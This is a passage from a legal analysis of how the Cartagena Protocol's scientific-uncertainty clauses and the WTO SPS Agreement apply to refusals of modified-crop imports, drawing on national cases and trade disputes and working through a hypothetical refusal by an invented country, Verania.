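The figures for LMOs intended for food, feed or processing are even poorer. Forty Parties had taken a decision on such commodities by 2011 and 47 by 2016, but the Secretariat did not ask how many of these decisions were refusals. It asked how many commodity LMOs each Party had approved. Seven of the 39 Parties that answered in 2011 had approved none, as had six of the 46 that answered in 2016. Some of these Parties may have refused everything they examined, while others may have decided something else, such as how to label a cargo.

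### Refusals that nobody published

The Clearing-House does not reliably fill these gaps, although Parties must send it their final decisions. The CBD Secretariat's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024) compared what Parties had written in those reports with what they had published in the Clearing-House. Of 21 Parties that reported approving imports for release, 18 had published no such decision. Mexico reported 86 release permits, but the Secretariat found only one matching record. The three Parties that reported refusals had published none of them. For commodities, 19 of the 33 Parties that reported decisions had published none (counting the European Union as one, because it decides for its members).

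Some import decisions do not appear in searches of the Biosafety Clearing-House because officials filed them under the wrong category, not because they kept them secret. At least one Party filed limited releases under "any other decisions". New Zealand said all its approvals were on the site, and Japan said it had notified its one approval, yet the Secretariat counted zero for both. The form for commodities did not require officials to separate import decisions from decisions on domestic use, a flaw the Secretariat has since corrected. Refusals could also have been misfiled.

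One of the missing refusals appears in Kenya's entry in the CBD Secretariat's *Detailed supporting information for the review of consistency* (2024). In 2018, Kenya rejected an application to release gypsophila, a cut flower that its developer had modified for colour. Kenya gave the applicant its reasons, as Article 10 requires, but did not give them to the public, and its entry does not repeat them. The reasons could have been a known hazard, a lack of data or a badly prepared application.

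Countries do not always give reasons for their decisions, even to the applicant. In 2016 the Secretariat asked Parties that had refused an import or attached conditions whether they had given reasons to the applicant and the Clearing-House. Of the 22 that answered, 12 had always done so and three had never given reasons, although the Protocol requires them for decisions on seed.

Counting the prohibitions in the Clearing-House presents another problem, because non-Parties also post decisions there and the clauses do not apply to them. In March 2012, four non-Parties had supplied 155 of the 479 records on releases and at least 223 of the 649 on commodities, according to the *CBD Secretariat's Analysis of Information on the Status of Implementation of the Protocol (2012)*.

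In 2024, in the CBD's decision CP-11/1, the Parties urged each other to make their Clearing-House records match their national reports, and encouraged the use of free-text boxes to explain answers in the next round of reports. By June 2026, 135 Parties had submitted reports for that round, the fifth, according to the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol. The 2024 comparison still appears to be the latest check of reported decisions against published ones, so there is little evidence on decisions made after about 2019.

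The Parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Compliance Committee had recommended that they remind each other to publish their biosafety laws and finish drafting the missing ones. If the Parties adopted it, this reminder would help exporters find out what rules they face, but it would not reveal past refusals. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026), citing the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports that eight of the decisions adopted on 23 October were made under the Protocol. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists the risk assessment of living modified organisms among the conference's subjects.

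### Why no total for the clauses exists

In 2011 and 2016, the CBD Secretariat invited Parties to describe in their own words what they do "in case of lack of scientific certainty" about a living modified organism. Most described their laws or listed the crops they had approved. Some Asian Parties replied in 2011 that scientific certainty was lacking, but the Secretariat does not link these replies to any decision.

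The boxes contain a few refusals. An Asian Party denied a request to import three modified maize varieties for poultry feed "based on risk assessments". A Latin American or Caribbean Party rejected one of two applications for soybeans, with no reason recorded. An African Party authorised a test of a crop modified for therapeutic purposes, then revoked the permit after an environmental impact assessment and ordered the plants destroyed.

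None of these cases can be classified with any confidence. "Based on risk assessments" could mean that the assessor found the maize would do harm or that the assessor could not tell. A refusal needs Article 11(8) only in the second situation. The African case looks more like a response to a specific finding, since the assessment changed the government's mind, but that finding could have been that nobody knew enough.

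A tick-box for the clauses would help, but only partly. Officials decide under a national statute and will normally cite that instead. The European Union, for instance, told the Secretariat that it applies its own legislation instead of the Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure. An authority may also refuse for several reasons at once, as Verania did, and someone then has to judge whether it would have refused without the uncertainty.

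Parties probably relied on the clauses for some of the refusals they reported, because small biosafety offices normally work with missing data. But no figures show that the clauses have become an important tool of import policy.

### Five well-known restrictions

People who write about precaution and modified crops tend to cite the same national cases. Whether a case is an example of the clauses depends on three things: the Protocol must have bound the state, the state must have decided on an import, and scientific uncertainty must have been the reason. (National bans in Europe and Mexico's measures on maize are just as famous, but both ended up before trade panels.)

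| Restriction | Did the Protocol bind the state? | Was it an import decision? | Was uncertainty the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, food aid, 2002 | No | Yes | Largely, mainly about health |
| Kenya, modified food, 2012 | Yes | Yes, but a general one | Yes, about health |
| Peru, moratorium, 2011 | Yes | Yes, but a general one | Partly |
| Switzerland, moratorium, 2005 | Yes | No, it concerns growing | Mostly not |
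| Philippines, court rulings, 2015 and 2024 | Yes | No, they concern trials and growing | Yes |

**Zambia** is the most frequently cited case and the clearest mismatch. In 2002, with more than two million people short of food, its government turned away maize from the United States because some of it was genetically modified. It sent scientists abroad to investigate and confirmed the refusal after they returned. Its main argument was that nobody had shown the maize to be safe for people who, unlike Americans, eat it at almost every meal. The government also worried that farmers would plant the grain, which could contaminate local maize and endanger exports to Europe.

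Zambia's refusal looks like a use of Article 11(8), but the Protocol was not yet in force, Zambia joined only in 2004, and the maize came from a non-Party. Had the clause applied, Zambia's best argument would have been that people might plant the grain, which could affect biodiversity. The health argument would have depended on whether risks to human health count on their own, which is unsettled. Milling the grain would have prevented planting, and several neighbouring countries accepted the maize once it was milled. Zimbabwe told the CBD Secretariat that it still mills modified grain under official supervision for this reason. An exporter would have asked why Zambia could not do the same.

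Kenya's ban on imports of genetically modified food comes closer to a refusal under the Protocol's uncertainty clauses. Kenya was a Party to the Protocol when its cabinet imposed the ban in November 2012, and the stated reason was insufficient evidence that such food was safe. The ban followed a French study, published two months earlier, that reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. Other scientists criticised the study because it used few animals, of a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted it in November 2013 as inconclusive.

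Kenya's ban still fits the clause badly. It covered genetically modified food in general, while the clause covers decisions on "the living modified organism in question". It also included processed food, to which the import procedures do not apply. The concern was whether the food was safe to eat, not its effect on biodiversity. The cabinet imposed the ban, although Kenya had a biosafety authority whose job was to examine individual organisms.

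That authority kept reviewing individual applications while the food ban was in force. Kenya approved insect-resistant maize and cotton for national performance trials in 2016 and rejected the gypsophila in 2018. These case-by-case decisions drew little attention compared with the sweeping ban. If Kenya applied the uncertainty clauses at all, it more likely did so in the gypsophila decision than in the ban.

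Kenya's ban remained in place for almost nine years after the study was retracted, and the Protocol did not require Kenya to review it sooner. The cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, citing a severe drought and reports from Kenyan and foreign food-safety bodies. Opponents went to court, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended imports and cultivation while it considered their appeal.

**Peru** passed a law in December 2011 that imposed a ten-year ban on importing or producing LMOs meant for release. Congress later extended the ban to the end of 2035. Peru, which joined the Protocol in 2004, is a centre of origin for the potato and has a great many maize varieties. The law was meant to give the country time to build laboratories, train people and map the native plants that modified crops might affect. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to the clauses in spirit, because a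 lack of baseline data is uncertainty "due to insufficient relevant scientific information".

Peru imposed its moratorium on all LMOs for release at once, before anyone had applied and without assessing any of them. Article 2(4) is the better legal basis for such a law, since it lets a Party protect biodiversity more strictly than the Protocol requires, provided it respects the Protocol and its other international obligations. Peru also has to enforce the moratorium against undeclared seed. It reported finding illegal modified maize in the northern region of Piura in 2016 and 2018. In 2018 it also found modified material in a batch of conventional alfalfa seed from Chile and sent the shipment back, according to the CBD Secretariat. To refuse the alfalfa at the border, officials needed only a positive laboratory test, not a judgement about risk.

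**Switzerland** does not really belong on the list, because its moratorium covers growing modified crops commercially and still allows authorised imports of modified food and feed, as well as research trials. Voters approved the moratorium for five years in November 2005, and parliament has kept extending it, most recently to 2030. Uncertainty played a part in the original campaign, but it does not explain the extensions very well, because a Swiss national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence of environmental harm from the crops it examined. In the 2016 reports, a Western government explained its blanket moratorium by "the unwillingness of the population to buy LMO containing products". The CBD Secretariat does not name the country, though the description fits Switzerland. The clauses do not cover consumer reluctance as a reason.

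In the **Philippines**, judges relied on uncertainty to block genetically modified crops. The Supreme Court stopped field trials of an insect-resistant aubergine in December 2015. It applied the precautionary principle from the country's own rules for environmental cases, and held that the principle is strongest when the evidence is uncertain and the possible harm is serious and irreversible. In July 2016 the court set its ruling aside because the trials had already ended. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for growing the same aubergine and for golden rice, which is modified to contain a precursor of vitamin A, again because the science was not settled.

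The Philippines is a Party, and the judges based their rulings on scientific uncertainty. But public institutions in the Philippines had developed both crops for local farmers, and the judges were ruling on permits to test and grow them there, so the cases did not involve imports. Meanwhile, the government reported approving five to nine LMOs for import and release, and ten or more commodities, but the Secretariat could not find any of these decisions published.

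### Why refusals are rare

The simplest and best explanation for the low totals is that most countries receive no applications they could refuse, though this applies only to seed. In 2011, 103 Parties told the Secretariat that they had never received a notification for a release. In 2016, 86 of the 120 that answered had received none in that reporting period. Western Parties were the most likely to receive one (about half had by 2011), and small island states were among the least likely. Companies apply where the market justifies the effort and approval seems likely, so the countries most inclined to refuse may never receive an application.

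Domestic law governs grain imports, but grain often enters without going through any procedure. Indonesia reported that importers of soybeans and maize from the United States and Argentina do not apply for a safety assessment, because they regard the mixed cargoes as unmodified. Another Asian Party said that soybeans had entered "but not gone through a proper risk assessment". Pakistan reported illegal imports of modified soybean and canola. In such cases the country never makes a decision, so uncertainty clauses don't help it.

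Lack of capacity is behind much of this. The CBD Secretariat found that by the end of 2011 only 63 of 141 Parties, including 11 of the 47 African ones, said they were able to carry out a risk assessment. Sixty Parties had no law or regulation for advance informed agreement, and some said they could not take decisions without one. Where regulators are weak, imports seem to enter unexamined, even though in theory these regulators should refuse more often, since they can rarely rule out harm and the clauses let them refuse on that basis. To refuse an import, a country needs a law, a file and someone to sign it, but grain can enter unexamined without any of these.

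General bans also remove the need for individual refusals, as they have in Peru. Two African Parties reported full moratoriums in 2011, and in 2016 one Party each from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean reported a blanket ban on releases. These are far too few to account for the hundred or so countries that had never received a notification. Bans probably have more effect on the kind of refusal that remains, because countries strongly opposed to modified crops tend to legislate against them, which leaves case-by-case refusals to countries that also approve many applications.

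The remaining explanation is fear of a trade dispute, which exporters' critics often mention. It is the hardest to test, because a ministry that wanted to refuse but did not dare to has nothing to report to the Secretariat. The national cases support it only weakly, since several governments chose blanket bans. These are harder to defend than a reasoned refusal of one organism, so a government that feared complaints above all would probably avoid them. But exporters may not think a small market is worth a lawsuit, so a country like Peru has less to fear than a large importer does. Verania should expect a complaint, because Norland's company wants its maize market and Verania has put its reasons for refusing in writing.

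## Defending a refusal under the WTO's rules on scientific evidence

Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so Norland's seed company has to persuade its own trade ministry that the Veranian market is worth a dispute. Norland must first ask Verania for consultations, and can request a panel if they reach no settlement within 60 days. A panel is usually three trade specialists, who hear both governments and question independent scientists when the facts are technical. Even if Norland wins, the company gets no compensation, because the panel can only recommend that Verania bring its decision into line with WTO rules. If Verania does not comply, the WTO can authorise Norland to raise tariffs on Veranian goods.

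Either government could then appeal, but the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. An appeal therefore leaves the dispute undecided, unless both sides have joined a substitute arbitration scheme. Panels still follow the Appellate Body's older rulings, which contain most of the law on scientific evidence.

Norland will not argue that Verania broke the Protocol, because panels hear only claims under WTO agreements. Norland's best option is the SPS Agreement, which requires health and pest-control measures to rest on scientific evidence.

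### Why the SPS Agreement covers a modified seed

The SPS Agreement can apply to genes in wild grass because its Annex A defines an SPS measure by its purpose. The agreement covers measures that protect animals or plants from pests and diseases, protect people or animals from toxins and contaminants in food and feed, protect people from diseases that animals or plants carry, or limit "other damage" from pests. Annex A counts wild plants as plants and weeds as pests.

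The panel in *EC–Biotech*, the 2006 ruling on Europe's treatment of modified crops, read these words broadly. It found that a plant can be a pest if it picks up a new gene and spreads where it is unwanted, a protein that causes allergies can be a toxin, and "other damage" includes damage to the environment. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "pest", but Verania should expect the next panel to do the same. Verania's fear that protected teosinte could crowd out unprotected plants therefore falls under the SPS Agreement.

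The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) does not cover some motives for refusing imports, such as ethical objections, consumers' wish to know what they are eating, and the fear of losing foreign buyers. Other WTO agreements govern these, mainly the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A government can invoke GATT's exceptions for protecting plant life and conserving natural resources without a formal risk assessment, so Norland would much rather argue under the SPS Agreement. That agreement also helps Verania, because under Article 2.4 a measure that meets its requirements is presumed to comply with GATT's rules on such measures.

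### The ordinary rule

Article 2.2 bars governments from maintaining an SPS measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", except where Article 5.7 applies. Panels ask whether the measure is rationally related to the evidence. A good example is *Japan–Apples*, which the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2003.

To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, Japan admitted American apples only if they came from inspected orchards with a 500-metre buffer zone and had been washed in chlorine. The evidence before the panel suggested that ripe apples without symptoms were unlikely to carry the infection. Even an infected apple could pass the bacteria to a living tree only through a series of unlikely events that nobody had reproduced in an experiment. The panel called the risk negligible and Japan's measure "clearly disproportionate" to it, so it found no rational relationship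 between the measure and the evidence. The Appellate Body agreed.

Japan had argued that the panel should view the evidence from Japan's own cautious standpoint. The Appellate Body disagreed, because panels must assess the facts objectively and may prefer the views of the experts they consult. So a panel will hear Verania's reading of the science but need not adopt it. On a smaller point, the panel sided with Japan and let it consider apples that might arrive through sorting errors or illegal shipments, without proof that American controls had ever failed. Verania can make the same argument about seed that villagers pass to one another.

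Under Article 5.1, SPS measures must also rest on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". For pests, the assessor must identify the pest and the harm it could do, evaluate how likely it is to enter, establish itself or spread, and do so "according to the sanitary or phytosanitary measures which might be applied". Japan's assessment from 1999 failed for several reasons:

- It considered all the plants that can carry fire blight together, although the risk from apple fruit differs from the risk from other hosts.
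- Where it did discuss apples, it showed that infection was possible but did not evaluate how probable it was.
- It examined only the restrictions Japan already had, and did not ask whether fewer of them would be enough.

Japan replied that these were questions of method and that each government could choose its own. The Appellate Body answered that a general discussion of the disease did not assess the risk, because a risk assessment must connect a harm with a cause. In a footnote it contrasted the "risk of cancer", which means little by itself, with the risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes.

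Verania's assessment largely avoids the first and last of these failures, because it deals with one maize and explains why isolation distances and monitoring would not work. It is weakest on probability. The authority has written that nobody knows how often the maize would cross with teosinte or whether the hybrids would thrive, and a panel may well decide that this does not evaluate likelihood at all. In that case, Verania would have to rely on Article 5.7.

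### The exception for provisional measures

Article 5.7 allows a government to act before it can complete a proper assessment. In *Japan–Apples* the Appellate Body repeated four conditions from its earlier report, the WTO's *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999), and a measure that fails any one of them fails altogether:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government adopts the measure on the basis of available pertinent information, which can include information from international organisations and the measures of other WTO members.
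3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The 1999 dispute is the main guide to the duties to research and review. Japan tested fumigation against the codling moth separately for every variety of fruit, so approval of one American apple variety did not carry over to others. The Appellate Body held that the information a government seeks must be germane to the risk assessment, and Japan had not collected data on whether varieties differed in a way that mattered. The reasonable period for review depends on how hard the information is to get. Here it was fairly easy to collect, but Japan had not reviewed its testing policy in the four years since the SPS Agreement took effect.

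| | Uncertainty clauses of the Protocol | Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lack of scientific certainty about the extent of potential adverse effects, due to insufficient information and knowledge | Scientific evidence too thin for an adequate risk assessment |
| Prior assessment | Required for seed and other LMOs for release; mostly a matter of national law for commodities | No complete assessment, but the measure must rest on available pertinent information |
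| Duty to seek information | None | Yes, on the government that restricts imports |
| Duration | No limit | Provisional |
| Who must start a review | The exporting Party or the notifier, by asking for one; the importing country may also act on its own | The importing country, without waiting for a request |

The Protocol tolerates open-ended refusals, but under Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement, a refusal becomes unlawful if the importing country does not research the risk and review its decision within a reasonable time.

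### Insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty

Governments most often misunderstand the trigger for provisional measures. Prevost (2005) notes that *Japan–Apples* was the first case to deal with it. Japan argued, as a fallback, that its apple rules were provisional. It distinguished "new uncertainty", when a new risk has hardly been researched, from "unresolved uncertainty", when scientists have studied a question at length without settling it. Japan said the uncertainty about fire blight was unresolved, because nobody had fully traced how the bacteria travelled between continents.

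The Appellate Body rejected Japan's argument because Article 5.7 refers to insufficient evidence, not to scientific uncertainty, and "the two concepts are not interchangeable". Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow a government to perform an adequate quantitative or qualitative risk assessment. On fire blight, the panel had 200 years of studies and practical experience, including good research on the specific points Japan raised. Some uncertainty remained, as it always does, but the evidence was sufficient to assess the risk.

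The Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 can apply even after a great deal of research, if the results are unreliable or inconclusive. A handful of good studies could be enough for a risk assessment, though. In *US–Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body added that evidence can become insufficient when new findings cast doubt on earlier conclusions. It rejected the panel's requirement of a "critical mass" of new evidence as too strict, but held that a scientific controversy alone is not enough.

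The Protocol's clauses cover more cases than Article 5.7. Suppose researchers have studied a modified rapeseed well enough for an assessor to conclude that its gene will probably reach wild relatives, with effects somewhere between trivial and moderate. If that range is wide because information is lacking, a Party can use Article 10(6), since the extent of the effects is still uncertain. It cannot use Article 5.7, because the evidence was sufficient to assess the risk.

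The country can still defend its refusal of the rapeseed by arguing that it rests on the assessment, including the uncertainty the assessment reports. The *EC–Biotech* panel accepted that when an assessment reports uncertainties or limits, a cautious government might sometimes be justified in adopting a stricter measure. This route helps a small ministry because a measure based on an adequate assessment does not have to be provisional. But the assessment must support the refusal, and a finding of "trivial to moderate" would support conditions on planting more easily than a ban.

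### Precaution in *EC–Hormones*

Before the Protocol existed, the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. The EC argued that the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law and should shape how the panel read the duty to assess risks. It did not claim that the ban was provisional. The United States answered that precaution was an "approach" and not a principle, and the Protocol's negotiators later had the same dispute.

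In the 1998 beef hormones case, the Appellate Body declined to settle the precautionary principle's status in international law, calling it unnecessary and probably imprudent to try. It said that the SPS Agreement does not list the principle as a ground for measures that would otherwise break the agreement's rules. Article 5.7 reflects the principle, which may also be relevant beyond that article. A panel deciding whether evidence is sufficient may bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with prudence when the harm could be irreversible, such as death. But precaution does not override the duty to base measures on a risk assessment, and the EC lost because its ban was not based on one. Its studies showed that hormones could cause cancer in general but did not address the residues in meat from treated cattle.

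Under the same ruling, a government may rely on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists rather than the mainstream view. If its experts disagree, it can therefore refuse an import based on the assessment of the more worried ones, but only if they assessed the product in question.

### *EC–Biotech*

The EC approved no new genetically modified crop for release after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until Europe had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. In *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, Howse and Horn (2009) describe the moratorium as a political decision to approve nothing more until governments had agreed on a more rigorous system. The moratorium was not written into any law, and the EC categorically denied to the panel that it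 existed.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, three members of the old Miami Group, brought the case, and the WTO established the panel on 29 August 2003. Besides seeking access to the European market, the United States complained in its first submission that the moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict modified products and hold back research, according to the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). The EC replied that it was defending every WTO member's right to assess such products carefully before allowing them on the market.

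The WTO's summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, divides the disputed measures into the general moratorium, delays to specific products, and bans by individual member states. The panel reported in September 2006 that a general moratorium had existed between June 1999 and August 2003, which the EC had denied (WTO 2006). The moratorium and most of the delays to specific products broke the agreement's rule on approval procedures.

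The EC lost on the moratorium on procedural grounds. According to InforMEA, a UN database on environmental treaties, the panel held that a decision to postpone decisions was not an SPS measure because it did not aim at any level of protection. The panel therefore never asked whether science justified the moratorium. But the moratorium affected the EC's approval procedures, which had to run without "undue delay" under Article 8 and Annex C. The EC had argued that the science was still developing and that better legislation was coming. The panel answered that the EC could have refused a product, or approved it with conditions or for a limited time, but could not postpone every decision.

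If a country keeps extending its deadline under Article 10 of the Protocol, an exporter from a WTO member can attack the extensions as undue delay, even if the authority has not refused anything. The authority would do better to refuse with good reasons.

The national bans bear more directly on refusals. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg together had nine bans on maize and rapeseed that the EC had already approved. They relied on a safeguard clause in European law that let a member state restrict an approved product if it had new grounds for concern. The panel first considered Article 5.7 and found that it did not protect any of the bans, because the evidence was sufficient for an assessment. The EC's own scientific committees had assessed every product before approval and, after reading the objections, had found no reason to change their conclusions.

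The governments then needed an assessment of their own under Article 5.1. They had studies, questions and critical comments, but the panel found that none of these evaluated the likelihood of harm as the agreement requires. They also had not explained how the EC committees' favourable assessments could justify a ban. All nine bans broke Article 5.1 and therefore Article 2.2.

Nobody appealed, and the WTO adopted the report on 21 November 2006. The EC had already resumed approving products in 2004. It settled with Canada in 2009 and with Argentina in 2010, while the United States reserved its right to retaliate. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that member states could ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that the crop was dangerous.

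Van den Bossche (2006), in *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech*, warned against reading too much into the findings, since the panel did not examine the EC's newer legislation. The panel also did not decide whether modified crops are safe. Still, the bans failed because of a mistake that any importing country could make by accident. If part of a government has already assessed a product favourably, that assessment can defeat the government's later claim that the evidence is insufficient.

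### Mexico's maize

The most recent big case is closer to Verania's, because Mexico is where farmers first domesticated maize and teosinte still grows there. It arose under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), whose chapter on health measures resembles the SPS Agreement and has a similar exception for provisional measures.

Mexico had already kept modified maize out of its fields. In February 2023 a presidential decree immediately banned it in dough and tortillas, and ordered government agencies to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed. Tomohiko Kobayashi of Otaru University of Commerce, in a Japanese summary of the case, lists Mexico's reasons as biodiversity, rural communities, food heritage and human health. The United States, which sold Mexico $5.6 billion of maize in 2024, asked for a panel in August 2023.

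Mexico presented the measures as precautionary. Its people eat far more maize than Americans do, much of it lightly processed, so a residue or protein that does no visible harm elsewhere might harm them. Mexico also pointed to the danger that genes from modified kernels would spread to native varieties. It compiled a large dossier of scientific literature to support its case, and also relied on the treaty's exceptions for public morals, natural resources and the rights of indigenous peoples.

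On 20 December 2024, a USMCA panel ruled against Mexico's measures on genetically engineered corn, and the United States won all seven of its claims. The panel's report, *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024), first concludes that the measures were not based on international standards or on an appropriate risk assessment. A dossier of studies that suggest a hazard does not evaluate how likely that hazard is for people who eat tortillas in Mexico. According to Kobayashi, the panel also treated the gradual replacement order as an SPS measure and thought it could have a chilling effect on trade.

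The Protocol was of little help to Mexico in the dispute because the United States and Canada, unlike Mexico, are not Parties and had not agreed to Article 11(8). The decree also fit the clause poorly, because it covered a whole category of maize rather than one organism. Most American maize goes to feed animals, and kernels that fall off a feed lorry can sprout, so banning modified maize in tortillas does little to protect native varieties. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper risk assessment.

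Mexico complied quickly. According to Opportimes, a business news site, its government disagreed with the ruling and maintained that its measures were consistent with treaties it had joined, but said it would respect the outcome. Mexico had a strong incentive to comply. The Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report* (2024) explains that a winning government may suspend trade benefits of equivalent effect until the parties settle. In February 2025 Mexico declared the disputed parts of the decree without effect, which the Office of the US Trade Representative welcomed in *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

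In March 2025 Mexico changed its restrictions by amending its constitution. Maize grown in the country must now be free of genetic modification, and other uses of modified maize require an official evaluation. Imported grain can still enter. Verania has roughly the same combination of a planting ban and continued grain imports, but reached it through a decision on one application.

### Verania's refusal under the four conditions

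Norland will spend most of its effort arguing that the evidence is sufficient for a risk assessment. It will produce toxicology data on the protein, published research on crossing between maize and teosinte, and its own authority's risk assessment. It will argue that any competent assessor could use these to conclude in words, without a numerical estimate, that the risk is low, which is all that *Japan–Apples* requires. Verania will answer that an SPS assessment concerns the likelihood of spread "within the territory of an importing Member". Nobody has data on hybrids with teosinte in Verania, and without such data an assessor cannot evaluate the harm.

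Verania has the slightly better argument. Norland's assessment threatens Verania's case less than the EC committees' opinions threatened Austria's or France's, because those opinions covered the European environment and Norland's assessment does not cover Verania's. Verania's own file on grain is the greater danger, because Norland will quote it to the panel if the officials who admitted this maize for milling wrote that escaped kernels posed a negligible risk to teosinte.

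Who bears the burden of proof under Article 5.7 is also unsettled. The *Japan–Apples* panel made Japan show that its measure qualified under the article, and Japan did not challenge this on appeal. Lang (2008) follows the Appellate Body in calling the article an exemption, and a government that claims an exemption normally has to prove that it qualifies. But the *EC–Biotech* panel called Article 5.7 a right and put the burden on the complaining country. Verania should prepare to prove that its refusal qualifies.

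The refusal easily meets the requirement that it be based on **available pertinent information**. The published evidence of crossing, the habits of seed exchange and the presence of teosinte are all relevant to the risk and support the measure Verania chose.

Verania's offer of a greenhouse study may not be enough, because the duty to seek further information falls on the government, and the company might decline. In *US–Continued Suspension* the Appellate Body expected a government to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it would take to fill them, although it need not guarantee results. Verania could start with two studies that require no modified seed. It could use genetic markers to count how often ordinary maize fertilises teosinte at the edges of fields, and it could spray some teosinte with insecticide to see whether protected plants set more seed than unsprayed ones. Neither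 study is expensive, and both would help show a panel that the government is trying to fill the gaps.

**Review within a reasonable time.** The review date of 30 June 2028 leaves enough time for the study and its analysis. But if the ministry lets the date pass without a review, Norland can bring its case in 2029 on that ground alone.

Meeting the requirements of Article 5.7 would answer the claims under Articles 2.2 and 5.1, but Norland has others. Under Article 5.6, a measure must not restrict trade more than necessary to reach the protection a country has chosen. Norland will propose planting only in districts without teosinte, an option Verania did not address in its reasons. Under Article 5.5, a country must avoid arbitrary differences in how it treats comparable risks if those differences result in discrimination or disguised protection. Norland will compare the seed with the grain.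 Verania will reply that farmers sow seed deliberately over whole fields, while only a few grains escape a mill. This reply is convincing if inspectors can show that so little grain escapes.

The minutes recording the trade ministry's fear of losing buyers will come out too. They do not make the ecological reasons false, and a panel would have to assess the evidence anyway. But the written decision does not mention the ministry's fear, which makes the minutes look more damaging than they are. It would have been safer to record the ministry's warning in the decision and state that it played no part.

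To survive all this, the file should contain:

- a record of the literature search, with the exact question that the existing studies cannot answer;
- an assessment of this maize in Verania, with a separate estimate, or a reasoned "unknown", for each step from pollen to harm;
- a comparison with the international standard for pest risk analysis, which has covered LMOs since 2004, and with other countries' decisions on the same maize;
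- each alternative considered, including regional planting, and why it would not give enough protection;
- the grain assessment, with inspection results from the mills;
- a research plan with a budget, a named institute and dates;
- the outcome of the promised review, whatever it turns out to be.

Complete documentation would not guarantee a win under Article 5.7, where governments have rarely succeeded. The EC came closest in *US–Continued Suspension*, where the Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against its provisional hormone bans but could not decide whether the bans were lawful.

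### Whether the two regimes are compatible

The two treaties are arguably compatible because a country can obey both at once. The Protocol does not forbid research, a review date or a comparison of alternatives, so a country can add these to a refusal without breaching it. Both treaties require scientific risk assessment, and the Protocol's phrase "insufficient relevant scientific information" is close enough to the WTO's "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient" that the same facts will often satisfy both. The facts behind Verania's refusal would do so if a panel accepted its argument about teosinte.

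Supporters of the Protocol made a related argument right after the interim *EC–Biotech* ruling. In *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Lim and Lim (2006) told the Protocol's Parties that countries could still adopt strict biosafety laws and reject an application, and that the EC was faulted only for not applying its own rules. This is a fair account of the moratorium, but it leaves out the national bans, in which governments did reject particular products and lost because of their evidence.

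The case against compatibility is that the Protocol permits some refusals that the SPS Agreement forbids. Refusing seed when the evidence is good enough for a risk assessment, or keeping up a refusal without research or review, can be lawful under the Protocol but break WTO rules. A country can comply with both treaties, but only by giving up some of the freedom the Protocol allows. This loss falls hardest on poor countries, because the duty to seek information costs money.

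In *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement of the World Trade Organization*, Islam (2021) criticises the SPS Agreement for treating scientific evidence as conclusive when science has inherent limits. The criticism is a little unfair, because Article 5.7 allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, but it describes Japan's experience well. Japan's doubts about fire blight had persisted despite more evidence, and Article 5.7 did not cover doubts of that kind.

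The incompatibility argument seems stronger for the cases that matter most to the Protocol's supporters. A careful refusal like Verania's can satisfy both treaties by meeting the WTO's standard, but the uncertainty clauses add almost nothing to its defence. They would help more if a panel had to read the SPS Agreement in light of the Protocol, which the *EC–Biotech* panel declined to do.

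## Which treaty prevails when the Protocol and WTO rules conflict

Suppose Verania had refused the maize but left out its sixth reason, which offered the greenhouse study and the review date. The Protocol would allow that refusal, and the SPS Agreement would probably forbid it. No tribunal has decided which treaty prevails in such a case. The argument starts from three recitals at the end of the Protocol's preamble, in the text that the Centre for International Law reproduces:

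- Trade and environment agreements "should be mutually supportive", with a view to sustainable development.
- No one may read the Protocol as "implying a change in the rights and obligations" that a Party already has from existing agreements.
- The recital about existing agreements "is not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

The recital about existing agreements is a savings clause, a provision that states how a treaty relates to rights and obligations under other treaties. On its own it would favour Norland, but the no-subordination recital seems to cancel that advantage.

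### The fight over the savings clause

The Cartagena talks collapsed in February 1999 mainly because governments disagreed about whether advance informed agreement should cover commodities and whether WTO rights should survive the Protocol, according to *The Biosafety Protocol and the World Trade Organization* (Gaston and Abate, 2000). *Treaties in Collision* (Saffrin, 2003) describes the dispute over WTO rights in detail. As legal counsel to the American delegation, Saffrin had inside knowledge of the talks but also represented one side.

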